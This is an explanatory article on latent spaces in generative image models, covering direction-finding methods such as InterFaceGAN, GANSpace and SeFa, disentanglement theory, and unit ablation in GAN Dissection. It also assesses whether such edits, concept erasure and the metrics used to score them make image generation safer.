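# Latent spaces in deep generative models, and whether controlling them makes generation safer

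## What is a latent space in a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text or sound resembling the examples in its training data. Most image generators start from a list of numbers, usually random, and turn it into a picture through many steps of arithmetic. This can be written as x = G(z), where z is the list of numbers (the latent code), G is the trained network and x is the picture. The code is called "latent", meaning hidden, because a user normally sees only x. The set of all values that z can take is a latent space, and so is the set of all values that a layer inside G can produce.

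Researchers care about these spaces because some movements in them change one feature of a picture that a person can name, such as whether a face smiles or trees stand in front of a church. A developer might use such movements to stop a generator from making harmful pictures. How well this works depends on where in the network the developer intervenes and how one decides that a picture is harmful.

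### Following one vector through three kinds of model

The simplest case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies one that generates images of kitchens. Its generator takes 512 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), passes them through 15 convolutional layers and outputs an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each layer applies many small filters to the previous layer's output. Each filter is called a unit, and its activation is the grid of numbers it outputs, one for each position in the image. During training, a second network learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, while the training procedure adjusts the generator to make the second network fail.

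A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a real image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. The penalty makes the model generative because, once the codes of real images follow this distribution, anyone can draw a new code from it and pass that code to the decoder, which then acts as G.

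Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In training, a network learns to predict the Gaussian noise that has been mixed into a real image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation, and Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of it goes into detail too fine to see. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder E turns an image x into a smaller grid, z = E(x). Training pulls the grid's values slightly toward the normal distribution, a technique borrowed from the variational autoencoder. All the denoising happens on this grid, and a single pass through the decoder then turns it into an image.

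A text encoder τ converts the prompt y into a series of vectors, the text embedding. The denoising network compares each position of the grid with every word vector and feeds a weighted mixture of those vectors into that position, an operation called cross-attention. The training loss is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², where ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy grid at step t, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the safety research, has this design.

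### Four things called "latent"

So far, z has stood for both a GAN's random input and a compressed picture. The literature also uses "latent" for at least four different things, so a claim about "editing the latent space" means little unless the reader knows which one is meant.

| Object | Where it sits | Edits that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Input code | The random vector of a GAN, or the starting noise of a diffusion model | Moving the code along a latent direction |
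| Activations | Between the layers, while the model runs | Switching units on or off; adding a fixed "steering vector"; turning down features that a second, smaller network (a sparse autoencoder) has picked out |
| Text embedding | The prompt, after the text encoder | Removing the harmful component from the word vectors |
| Compressed image | The grid that latent diffusion denoises | Guidance, which pushes each denoising step toward or away from a description |

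These objects also differ in how much of the image they determine. A GAN's input code determines the whole image. In a diffusion model, the starting noise does so only if the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, as Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. The activations at the network's narrowest layer, called h-space, determine most of the content but not the background.

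### Why the space is smooth, and why nobody labelled it

Moving in a straight line from one latent code to another changes the picture gradually. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, treat this as a well-established observation about GANs, and Haas and colleagues report the same for the starting noise of diffusion models. This is partly because the layers of G are continuous functions, so a small enough change in z cannot make x jump, though continuity does not determine how small the change must be. The rest probably comes from training, because nearly every code in the bulk of the bell curve has to yield a plausible picture, and a network of limited size can do that more easily by varying its pictures gradually than by storing an unrelated one at every point. The variational autoencoder builds in smoothness more directly,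 because its encoder gives each image a small cloud of codes and the decoder must rebuild the same image from anywhere in the cloud.

Nothing in training requires a direction that means "age" or "nudity". In a GAN, rotating every latent code before it enters the generator would produce the same population of images, because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. The discriminator would score those images the same, so the loss does not favor giving any particular coordinate a meaning. The GAN that Bau and colleagues studied was also trained without human labels. A text-to-image diffusion model receives captions, but its loss measures only errors in predicted noise and does not reward an inner layer for giving a concept its own direction.

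Where directions in the latent space match properties we can name, they are a by-product of training and reflect correlations in the data. Shen and colleagues give the example that older people wear eyeglasses more often, so making a generated face look older tends to add glasses too. Researchers call this entanglement, and it means that a safeguard that suppresses one property may disturb another.

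### One output, every run, or the weights

Shen and colleagues edit a face by replacing its latent code z with z + αn, where n is a direction of length one and α is the distance to move. The edit changes only that image, because the next user starts from a new code. This works well for retouching, but it doesn't protect anyone unless the system applies it automatically.

A developer can instead change what happens inside the network on every run, for instance by setting certain units to zero regardless of the prompt. Guidance is similar in practice because it also acts each time the model generates and leaves the trained weights unchanged. The protection is in the software around the model, so a company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce it, but a person who has downloaded the model can delete the code.

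The remaining option is to alter the weights, the stored numbers that define G. Every copy of the edited file then includes the change. According to Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, some methods retrain the denoising network, many edit only its cross-attention layers, and at least one trains the text encoder to resist attack. Altering the weights may damage everything else the model does. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give that risk as the motive for methods that leave the weights unchanged. They also distinguish between stopping a model from showing a concept and removing what it needs to draw that concept, since a model may do the first while still retaining the ability.

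### What counts as harmful

Most of this research borrows its definition of unsafe content from a questionnaire for people who publish datasets. Question 16 asks whether the data, "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) turned this into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They add that such judgements vary between cultures and change over time. Liu and colleagues list other targets for removal, including the faces of real people, such as Donald Trump, and the styles of artists. These raise privacy or copyright concerns, though the image itself may look harmless.

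No single image can prove biased depiction, so a filter that inspects images one at a time cannot find it. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "japanese body" and the same phrase for 49 other countries, and made 100 images for each. More than 75 percent of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35 percent. The training data had a similar bias. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90 percent were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent across countries.

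The same team built the benchmark that most later work uses, called I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts". They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords describing the seven categories. For each keyword they collected the prompts behind the top 250 results, which left 4,703 prompts after they removed duplicates. Lexica matches search terms to images, not to the wording of prompts, so many of these prompts sound innocent. An automatic rater of toxic language flagged only 1.5 percent of them, so a filter on bad words would have let nearly all of them through. The team's detectors still classified 39 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these prompts as inappropriate. The rate was highest for shocking content, at 52 percent.

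I2P has no category for likenesses or for bias. Its prompts also come from ordinary users, who write differently from people trying to defeat a safeguard. Kil and colleagues use separate collections of adversarial prompts to cover those attempts.

### How researchers keep score

Two detectors, NudeNet and Q16, do most of the counting. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Q16 covers the wider range and is named after the question above. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it by tuning CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on 962 pictures that human raters had judged morally bad and 712 they had judged good. They intended it for a cautious first pass over a dataset, with a person checking the results, and they warn that it reflects the raters' norms.

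NudeNet and Q16 both detect nudity poorly in generated images. Liu and colleagues found that NudeNet caught 57 percent of it and Q16 caught 6 percent, though most of the images that each detector flagged did contain nudity. Schramowski and colleagues, however, had found that Q16 flagged too many images, with a false alarm rate of roughly 9 percent on I2P. Both results can be true because Q16 was trained on scenes of harm and degradation, and nudity was not its main subject.

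NudeNet's scores also depend on which body parts the researcher counts. The I2P team counted only exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* (2026) marks an I2P image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet detects any of nine classes, which include feet, armpits and bellies. *ScaleErasure* (2026) shows how much this choice matters by breaking the detections down by body part. The unedited generator had 1,042 detections, of which 485 were armpits. After an erasure method called UCE, the total fell by more than a third, to 646, but armpits account for 381 of the 396 fewer detections. Detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303.

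Some methods use NudeNet during generation and then use it again to evaluate the results. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that this can bias the reported safety figures.

For side effects, researchers mostly report two numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, asks whether a batch of generated images resembles a batch of real ones. An image classifier called Inception converts every picture to a vector, and the software computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each batch, with r for real and g for generated:

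FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

A lower score is better, and zero means that the two summaries are identical. The CLIP score instead measures how well the image matches the prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, and higher is better.

FID combines realism and variety into one figure, so a bad score does not show which of them failed. A good score is not much more informative. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored 10,000 real photographs against the full ImageNet collection of 1.2 million and got 4.13; with 50,000 they got 0.85. A model that had only memorised a small part of its training data could do as well. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, which is better than the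 1.68 for held-out real photographs, although people can still easily tell the generators' output from photographs. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) stresses another limit, that FID is calculated without the prompt.

The CLIP score does take the prompt into account, with mixed success. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), two generators scored higher than real photographs paired with their own captions, while human judges thought the real pairs matched best. Liu and colleagues found that scores for images with and without nudity overlap heavily, so a CLIP score cannot confirm that an erased concept is gone.

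The worst gap is between the two kinds of measure, because researchers usually compute FID and CLIP score on harmless prompts and run the detectors on sensitive ones. Kil and colleagues point out that a method that turns every sensitive prompt into visual noise therefore passes both tests, since NudeNet detects no body in the noise and classifies it as safe. They used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to sort images into four classes, including one for images with no relevant content, which do not count as successes. On one set of attack prompts, NudeNet flagged 1 percent of the images from a combination of two earlier safeguards and 11 percent of those from Kil and colleagues' own method. Under the new grading, their method did better, with an average success rate of 95 percent compared with 87 percent for the combination.

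That grader's scores favour the method of the people who chose it, so it matters whether outside judges agree with them. Twenty volunteers labelled a sample of images, 328 of which received at least three votes. On those, the grader's label matched the majority's 62 percent of the time, or 83 percent once the two milder classes were merged. The grader identified 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, but it also put 53 others in that class.

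## What does a direction in latent space represent?

Researchers look for latent directions in a GAN after it is trained. Some start with a property they can name and search for the direction that changes it. Others compute a list of directions from the network and look at the generated images to see what each one does.

### Starting from a label

InterFaceGAN, a method by Shen and colleagues, starts from a label, such as "smiling". They applied it to PGGAN, a generator of celebrity faces whose latent code has 512 numbers. They generated faces from 500,000 random codes, and a separate classifier, trained on labelled photographs, scored each face for five properties: pose (turned left or right), smile, age, gender (male or female) and eyeglasses. They needed so many faces partly because PGGAN rarely generates faces with eyeglasses.

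For each property, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They left out the middle because the classifier makes more mistakes there, such as in judging the age of middle-aged people. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points, to 70 percent of these faces. The points here are latent codes, so the boundary is a hyperplane in the 512-dimensional latent space. The unit vector n perpendicular to this hyperplane is the latent direction for the property.

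The method assumes that a face's score for the property is λ(n·z), where n·z is the signed distance of the code from the boundary and λ is a constant. The edit z' = z + αn then raises the score by λα for every face.

Shen and colleagues tested each boundary on the 6,000 clear cases they held back and on the 480,000 faces they did not select. In a longer paper, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), Shen, Yang and colleagues also edited 2,000 faces along each direction and rescored them with the classifier.

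| Property | Accuracy on clear cases | Accuracy on unselected faces | Average change in the property's own score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% | 0.53 |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% | 0.60 |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% | 0.50 |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% | 0.59 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% | 0.24 |

Accuracy on the clear cases overstates how well the method works, because they exclude every face that is hard to sort. Accuracy on unselected faces is harder to interpret, because some of the errors probably come from the classifier rather than the boundary.

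The edits work well up to about 5 units from the boundary, beyond which the picture no longer looks like the same person. Fewer than one random Gaussian code in a million lies more than 5 units from any given boundary, because n·z follows a standard normal distribution. Editing PGGAN's codes could turn a head almost to profile, although its training photographs contain few such poses. The team also found a direction for image quality by labelling 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and fitting a boundary in the same way. Moving codes across this boundary repaired some of the faces.

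### When one direction changes two things

The eyeglasses direction produced the weakest edit in the table, and it changed apparent gender more than it changed eyeglasses. Moving along it raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24 and the age score by 0.19, and moved the gender score toward "male" by 0.37. Moving along either the age or the gender direction raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.08.

The angles between the directions show the same connection. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Shen and colleagues measured cosines of 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses, 0.49 between age and gender, and 0.38 between age and eyeglasses. Pose and smile were nearly at right angles to every other direction. Across the generated faces, the classifier's scores for the same three pairs had correlations of 0.47, 0.42 and 0.35. The longer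 paper found very similar correlations in the real training photographs, which suggests that PGGAN had learned them from the data.

A small example shows how to reduce this entanglement. Suppose that a latent code had only two numbers, that the eyeglasses direction were n₁ = (0.8, 0.6), and that the age direction were n₂ = (0, 1). A step of 2 along n₁ moves the code by (1.6, 1.2). The position along the age direction therefore rises by 1.2, although the user asked only for glasses. The remedy is to subtract from n₁ the part that points along n₂:

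n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

A step of 2 along the new vector moves the code by (1.6, 0) without changing its position along the age direction. Shen and colleagues call this conditional manipulation. They used it to make PGGAN's faces older without also making them look male, and to add glasses while keeping age and gender steady.

The correction makes the edit weaker. In the example, the step of 2 now moves the code only 1.28 along the original eyeglasses direction. Restoring the full movement of 2 requires a displacement of 2.5, which brings the code closer to the region where faces become distorted. In general, if c is the cosine between the two directions, the projected step keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its original effect. If every person with glasses in the training data were old and every person without them young, the two labels would sort the faces identically,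 so the two boundaries would coincide and c would be 1. The subtraction would then leave a vector of zeros, so these labels could not provide a direction that changes glasses but not age.

Projection also protects only the properties that someone thought to list. In one edit where the team held eyeglasses and age fixed, the person's hair blended into the background. The team suggests training a background classifier and adding the corresponding direction to the list, but a developer would have to notice each side effect before correcting it.

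### A learned space between the code and the picture

A direction can have different effects in different parts of the latent space, partly because of how the input codes are distributed. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, illustrate this with an imaginary training set that contains no long-haired men. Codes are drawn from a fixed normal distribution, and every code has to produce a plausible face, so no region of the input space can produce long-haired men. Other faces fill the space they would have occupied, which bends the map from codes to faces. A straight step toward "male" may then shorten the hair in one part of the space and leave it unchanged in another.

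Their generator, StyleGAN, therefore first passes the latent code z through a small network of eight layers. This network turns z into another vector of 512 numbers, w, which then controls every image layer. Researchers call the space of latent codes Z and the space of w vectors W. The vectors in W don't have to follow a bell curve, so the small network can straighten out much of the bending. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour this because they thought realistic faces would be easier to generate from a representation whose factors are separate.

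"A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks" tested how cleanly latent space separates 40 facial attributes. It fitted a hyperplane for each attribute and measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once one knew which side a point was on. A perfect score is 1, and higher scores are worse. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in its input space, and the finished StyleGAN scored 3.79 in its intermediate space, W. When a small network was added in front of the traditional generator to map input codes to an intermediate space, that space scored 6.52, while the score of the input space rose to 170.29. FID, a measure of image quality, still improved slightly. The input space can become almost arbitrarily tangled without hurting the pictures once the image layers no longer read the input code directly.

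Edits in W also preserve a person's identity better than edits in Z. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to measure the distance between faces before and after editing, where 0 means the same identity. In StyleGAN, changing gender gave a distance of 0.51 in Z and 0.40 in W, and adding glasses gave 0.49 in Z and 0.37 in W.

But projection cannot fix one failure in W. Making a face much older still adds eyeglasses, even though the fitted directions there are almost all at right angles to one another. Shen and colleagues explain that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already included eyeglasses, and that this direction happened to be nearly at right angles to the separate eyeglasses direction. The measured overlap between the two is therefore close to zero, and subtracting it changes almost nothing. Because a small cosine shows only that two fitted boundaries are nearly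 at right angles, someone has to look at the edited pictures to find out whether an edit adds glasses.

Separation improves again one step further into the network, where each image layer converts w into a set of "style" numbers, one per channel, that control how strongly the channel contributes. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) scored how far each coordinate of a space tracks a single facial attribute, with 1 as the maximum. For StyleGAN2, a later version, the input space scored 0.31, W 0.54 and the style numbers 0.75. Many single style numbers controlled a very local feature, such as the shape of an ear or the presence of an earring. Finding the style numbers for a chosen attribute took only 10 to 30 example pictures, whereas InterFaceGAN uses about 20,000 labelled faces. How entangled two properties look therefore depends on where in the network one measures,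 as well as on the data.

### Finding directions without labels

Methods that rely on classifiers can find directions only for properties that someone has already built a classifier for. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this limit by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA would be useless on the input codes, because they come from a standard Gaussian, which spreads equally in every direction. The team therefore converted a million codes into StyleGAN's w vectors and ran PCA on those. BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, has no such intermediate space, so they ran PCA on the activations of an early layer and used linear regression to find the matching directions in the input space.

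PCA ranks the directions but does not label them, so a person has to move along each one and judge what changes. In all the models examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout fell within roughly the first 20 components. In a generator of cat images, holding the first eight components fixed and randomising the other 504 kept the animal's pose while changing its appearance. Doing the same with eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance.

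Some components mixed several properties. One in the face model both turned the head and changed apparent gender. Because StyleGAN feeds w separately to each image layer, the team could apply that component to the first three layers only, which turned the head with little other change. This method needs no labels, but someone still has to try different layers and look at the results.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, need no sample images either. Their method, SeFa, examines the first operation that the generator applies to a latent code, y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of trained weights and b a fixed vector. Replacing z with z + αn changes the result by αAn, regardless of z. If An is zero, the edit has no effect at all, so Shen and Zhou look for the directions that A stretches most:

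maximise ‖An‖² subject to n·n = 1

Setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAn = λn, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, the vectors that this matrix scales without turning. They are ranked by eigenvalue λ, largest first. For example, if A tripled the first coordinate of a two-number code and left the second unchanged, the first coordinate would be the top direction. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that it is nearly the same as applying PCA to the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to the vectors that pass through the network.

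On the PGGAN face model, SeFa came close to InterFaceGAN for some properties. Its pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, and its gender direction changed the gender score by 0.55. However, the gender direction also raised the age score by 0.46, while InterFaceGAN's gender direction, which was fitted with labels, raised it by 0.20. SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses. The best candidate was the gender direction, which raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou attribute this to glasses changing too little of the picture to rank high in a search for large variations.

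Härkönen and colleagues also found that their directions reflected patterns in the training photographs. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or city streets, probably because advertisers photograph them that way. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some edits worked only on certain faces. The "wrinkles" direction aged adults but barely affected children, and the lipstick direction had little effect on male faces. These failures contradict InterFaceGAN's assumption that a step of a given size adds the same amount to every face's score.

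### Why unlabelled images are not enough

These methods all search a generator that has already been trained. A more ambitious aim is to train a model on unlabelled images so that each coordinate of its latent code controls one real factor, such as the angle of a head. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data.

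Suppose two or more independent factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), determine each image. The theorem shows that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, yet f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.

Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the angle of a head and z₂ the colour of the hair, each following a standard bell curve, and define

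u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new numbers u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that takes u, recovers z from it and then draws the picture produces the same images with the same probabilities as one that takes z directly. But in the generator that takes u, changing u₁ alone both turns the head and recolours the hair. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which generator made them, and so cannot know whether a method that perfectly recovers z₁ and z₂ has found the true factors or should have found u₁ and u₂ instead.

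The proof generalizes the rotation argument for Gaussian codes. For independent factors with other distributions, it transforms each one to be Gaussian, rotates them together, then reverses the transformation. The result therefore also covers uniform distributions, which rotation alone would change.

The theorem does not rule out success on real images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that this structure could lead a model to learn z instead of a scrambled version. The theorem does mean that a method needs an assumption or a label. InterFaceGAN uses labels. GANSpace and SeFa assume that the largest variations are the meaningful ones, then rely on a person to name them.

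The assumptions built into the usual training methods were not reliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from each run's random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, did not reliably identify the runs with high disentanglement scores.

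The theorem also assumes independent factors, which is the easier case. Age and eyeglasses, for example, are not independent in photographs of people. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that, under mild technical conditions, a model that draws its latent coordinates independently, as a standard variational autoencoder does, can match correlated data perfectly only if those coordinates are entangled. If one coordinate controlled only age and another only glasses, the model would give glasses to the young as often as to the old, which does not match the data. Matching the training data more closely can therefore make it harder to control factors separately.

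*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* reports a study of 4,260 models. When two factors were correlated in the training data, the models tended to encode them together, so changing one latent coordinate could change both. The study found two ways to reduce this problem. One uses a small number of labels to correct the coordinates after training. The other trains on pairs of images that differ in only some factors, such as neighbouring frames of a video.

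Labels help only if the training goal is also right. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with every factor labelled, no model can store correlated factors in statistically independent parts of its code. If age and glasses are correlated, for example, knowing someone's age helps predict whether they wear glasses. The paper proposes a weaker goal, that once the true age is known, the part of the code for age should give no further information about glasses. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the independence requirement and rewards a model when parts taken from different images combine into a valid new image. When the researchers correlated up to three pairs of factors in a set of simple 3D scenes, a standard disentanglement score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. The method still depends on an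 assumption the researchers make in advance about how parts may combine.

### What a direction is evidence of

If a boundary separates the codes of faces with and without glasses, the latent code contains information that predicts the classifier's label. A successful edit is stronger evidence, because it shows that the generator uses whatever varies along the direction to produce the image. Neither result shows that the direction represents the human concept it is named after. In PGGAN, the "eyeglasses" direction mixes glasses with apparent maleness and age, in proportions that come from a collection of celebrity photographs. The name comes from the classifier, and researchers usually test edits with a classifier of the same kind, so a mistake in the labels could go unnoticed.

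A safeguard built on such a direction would have the same weakness. Stable Diffusion, for example, links the word "japanese" with nudity. A direction fitted to a nudity detector in that model could well include some of that link, so suppressing the direction might change people's apparent ethnicity as well as their clothing.

A generator may be able to produce an attribute even when a search finds no direction for it. SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in the same PGGAN model in which InterFaceGAN had found one, although the model could generate faces with eyeglasses. So a developer who finds nothing harmful among a generator's largest variations has not shown that it cannot produce harmful images.

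## What did Bau and colleagues learn by switching units on and off?

A direction such as InterFaceGAN's combines hundreds of numbers in a latent code. Bau and colleagues looked inside the network for something simpler, single units that each help to draw one kind of object. They switched those units off or on and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Their 2020 paper extends *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which ran similar tests on other scenes.

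The generators in both papers made ordinary scenes such as kitchens, churches and bedrooms, and neither paper tested harmful content. Their evidence about safety is therefore indirect. It concerns how completely a developer can remove trees or windows from generated pictures when nobody is trying to put them back.

### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues find out what a unit corresponds to by comparing its grid of activations with a map of the objects in the finished picture. A separate segmentation network makes the map by marking which pixels belong to a tree, a window and so on. The network can label 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours.

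The method, network dissection, enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the image and converts it to a yes-or-no map. The cut-off t_u is the level that the unit exceeds at only 1 percent of positions, counted over all images:

P[a_u(x, p) > t_u] = 0.01

In this formula, a_u(x, p) is the activation of unit u at position p in image x. The software then calculates the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's map and each concept's map. This is the number of positions in both maps divided by the number in at least one.

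Suppose that, out of 10,000 positions in a sample, the unit exceeds its cut-off at 100 and the segmentation network marks windows at 300. If 60 positions are in both maps, then 100 + 300 − 60 = 340 are in at least one, and the IoU is 60/340, or about 18 percent. If curtains cover 200 positions and share 20 with the unit, their IoU is 20/280, or about 7 percent. The unit gets the label "window" because windows have the higher IoU. Bau and colleagues ignore matches with an IoU below 4 percent.

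That minimum is stricter than it sounds. A unit exceeds its cut-off at only 1 percent of positions, so it cannot cover a large object. If windows filled a tenth of all positions, a unit active only on windows would score just 10 percent. The maps are rough, however. The segmentation network's average IoU against human labels is 23.4 percent for objects and 28.8 percent for parts.

In the kitchen GAN, the fifth of the 15 layers matched the most objects and parts. Among its 512 units, Bau and colleagues report 19 object units, 41 part units, six colour units and one material unit. *GAN Dissection* found a similar pattern in a generator of living rooms. Almost no unit in the first layer matched an object, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 onwards units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A developer who wants to remove a kind of object would therefore start in the middle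 of the network.

Many concepts matched several units. In the kitchen GAN, ovens and chairs each matched several, and in the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas. Bau and colleagues also compared 800 kitchens in which windows filled more than 5 percent of the picture with 800 that had no such window. Unit 314, which matches parts of windows, tended to be more active in the first group. Predicting a large window whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 8.03 was right 78.2 percent of the time. But the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 was inactive, which suggests that other units can produce them too.

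### Switching units off

A unit might be active wherever trees appear without helping to draw them. To test for this, *GAN Dissection* treats the generator as two parts. The layers up to a chosen point turn the latent code z into activations, r = h(z), and the remaining layers turn those into the picture, x = f(r). An experimenter can overwrite some units in r, leave the others alone and let f finish the picture. Setting units to zero is called ablation, and forcing them to a high value is called insertion. The average causal effect of a set of units on a class of object c is

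δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over positions and latent codes. If trees covered 30 percent of positions with the units on and 10 percent with them off, the effect would be 0.2. The paper also divides by how common the class is, so that a rare object can be compared with a common one.

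In their 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues took a GAN trained on photographs of churches and ranked the 512 units of its fourth layer by how closely each unit's activation overlapped with trees, measured by intersection over union (IoU). They set the top 20 units to zero and generated 10,000 random images. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent, and removing more units reduced it further. They judged the pictures about as realistic as before, and the buildings did not change.

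The edited picture showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had computed parts of the building that the tree then hid. The later layers may instead have filled the gap with whatever usually surrounds it. Either way, the generator replaces the missing object with something the developer does not choose.

The team also studied an image classifier, where removing 20 units did more damage. For each of 365 types of scene, they found the 20 units, again out of 512, that most hurt recognition of that scene when removed one at a time. With all 20 removed, the network's accuracy at telling the scene from all others fell to 53.0 percent on average, where guessing gives 50 percent. Part of the difference may arise because they chose the classifier's units by the damage each one caused, but chose the tree units only by overlap.

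How much of an object disappears also depends on the object and the scene. In *GAN Dissection*, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. In some scenes, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the training photographs of a scene almost always include it, as with chairs in a conference room. If the same is true of harmful content, switching off units would work worst on a generator trained mostly on such content.

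### Switching units on

Bau and colleagues also forced units on in the church GAN. They chose the 20 units in the fourth layer that best matched doors and raised each one to its cut-off t_u at a single position. They repeated this at every position in 10,000 images and counted the new door pixels.

Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never on trees or in the sky. The same change to the same units produced doors whose size and style varied to suit each building. The team used this technique to make a painting program in which each brush controls 20 units. When a user painted a dome over a steeple, the generator replaced the steeple and fitted the dome to the rest of the church.

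*GAN Dissection* switched on door units in the fourth layer and traced the effect through the network. The changes grew until about the twelfth layer, and the effect on the late layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers combine the door signal with information about its surroundings. The paper does not explain how they suppress a door in the wrong place. They probably do so because the training photographs contain no doors in the sky, so the discriminator would have learned to reject pictures that do.

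### What this means for blocking content

The 53.3 percent figure is based on pixel counts, so it doesn't show how many images still contain trees. It could result from removing about half the trees in every image or all the trees from about half the images. The difference hardly matters for trees, but a developer who wants to prevent sexual images needs to know how many images still contain any nudity, because one with a smaller nude body would still be a failure.

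Each concept is spread over many units, so switching off more of them can remove more of the concept. It also raises the risk of damaging something else, because units lower in the ranking match the concept less closely.

The door experiment shows another limit. Later layers process any edit made in the fourth layer, so the same edit can have a large effect in one place and none in another. This keeps the painting program's results plausible, but it also means that a safeguard that works in tests on one kind of scene may fail in another, as the windows in conference rooms and bedrooms showed.

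Anyone who has downloaded the generator could also use the same ranking of units to add an object, by raising the listed units' activations instead of switching them off.

Nobody in these tests tried to get around the edit, either. The GANs take no prompt, and the experimenters drew the latent codes at random rather than searching for ones that still produced trees after the edit, so the 53.3 percent is an average over ordinary pictures. A user of a text-to-image model can ask for the forbidden object in many ways and keep only the attempts that work.

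The closest thing to a safeguard in either paper is a method for repairing the obvious visual defects that GANs sometimes produce. For *GAN Dissection*, the team looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer, and in about 10 minutes they picked out 20 units linked to defects. Setting these to zero improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Paid raters favoured the repaired picture over the original in 72.4 percent of judgements.

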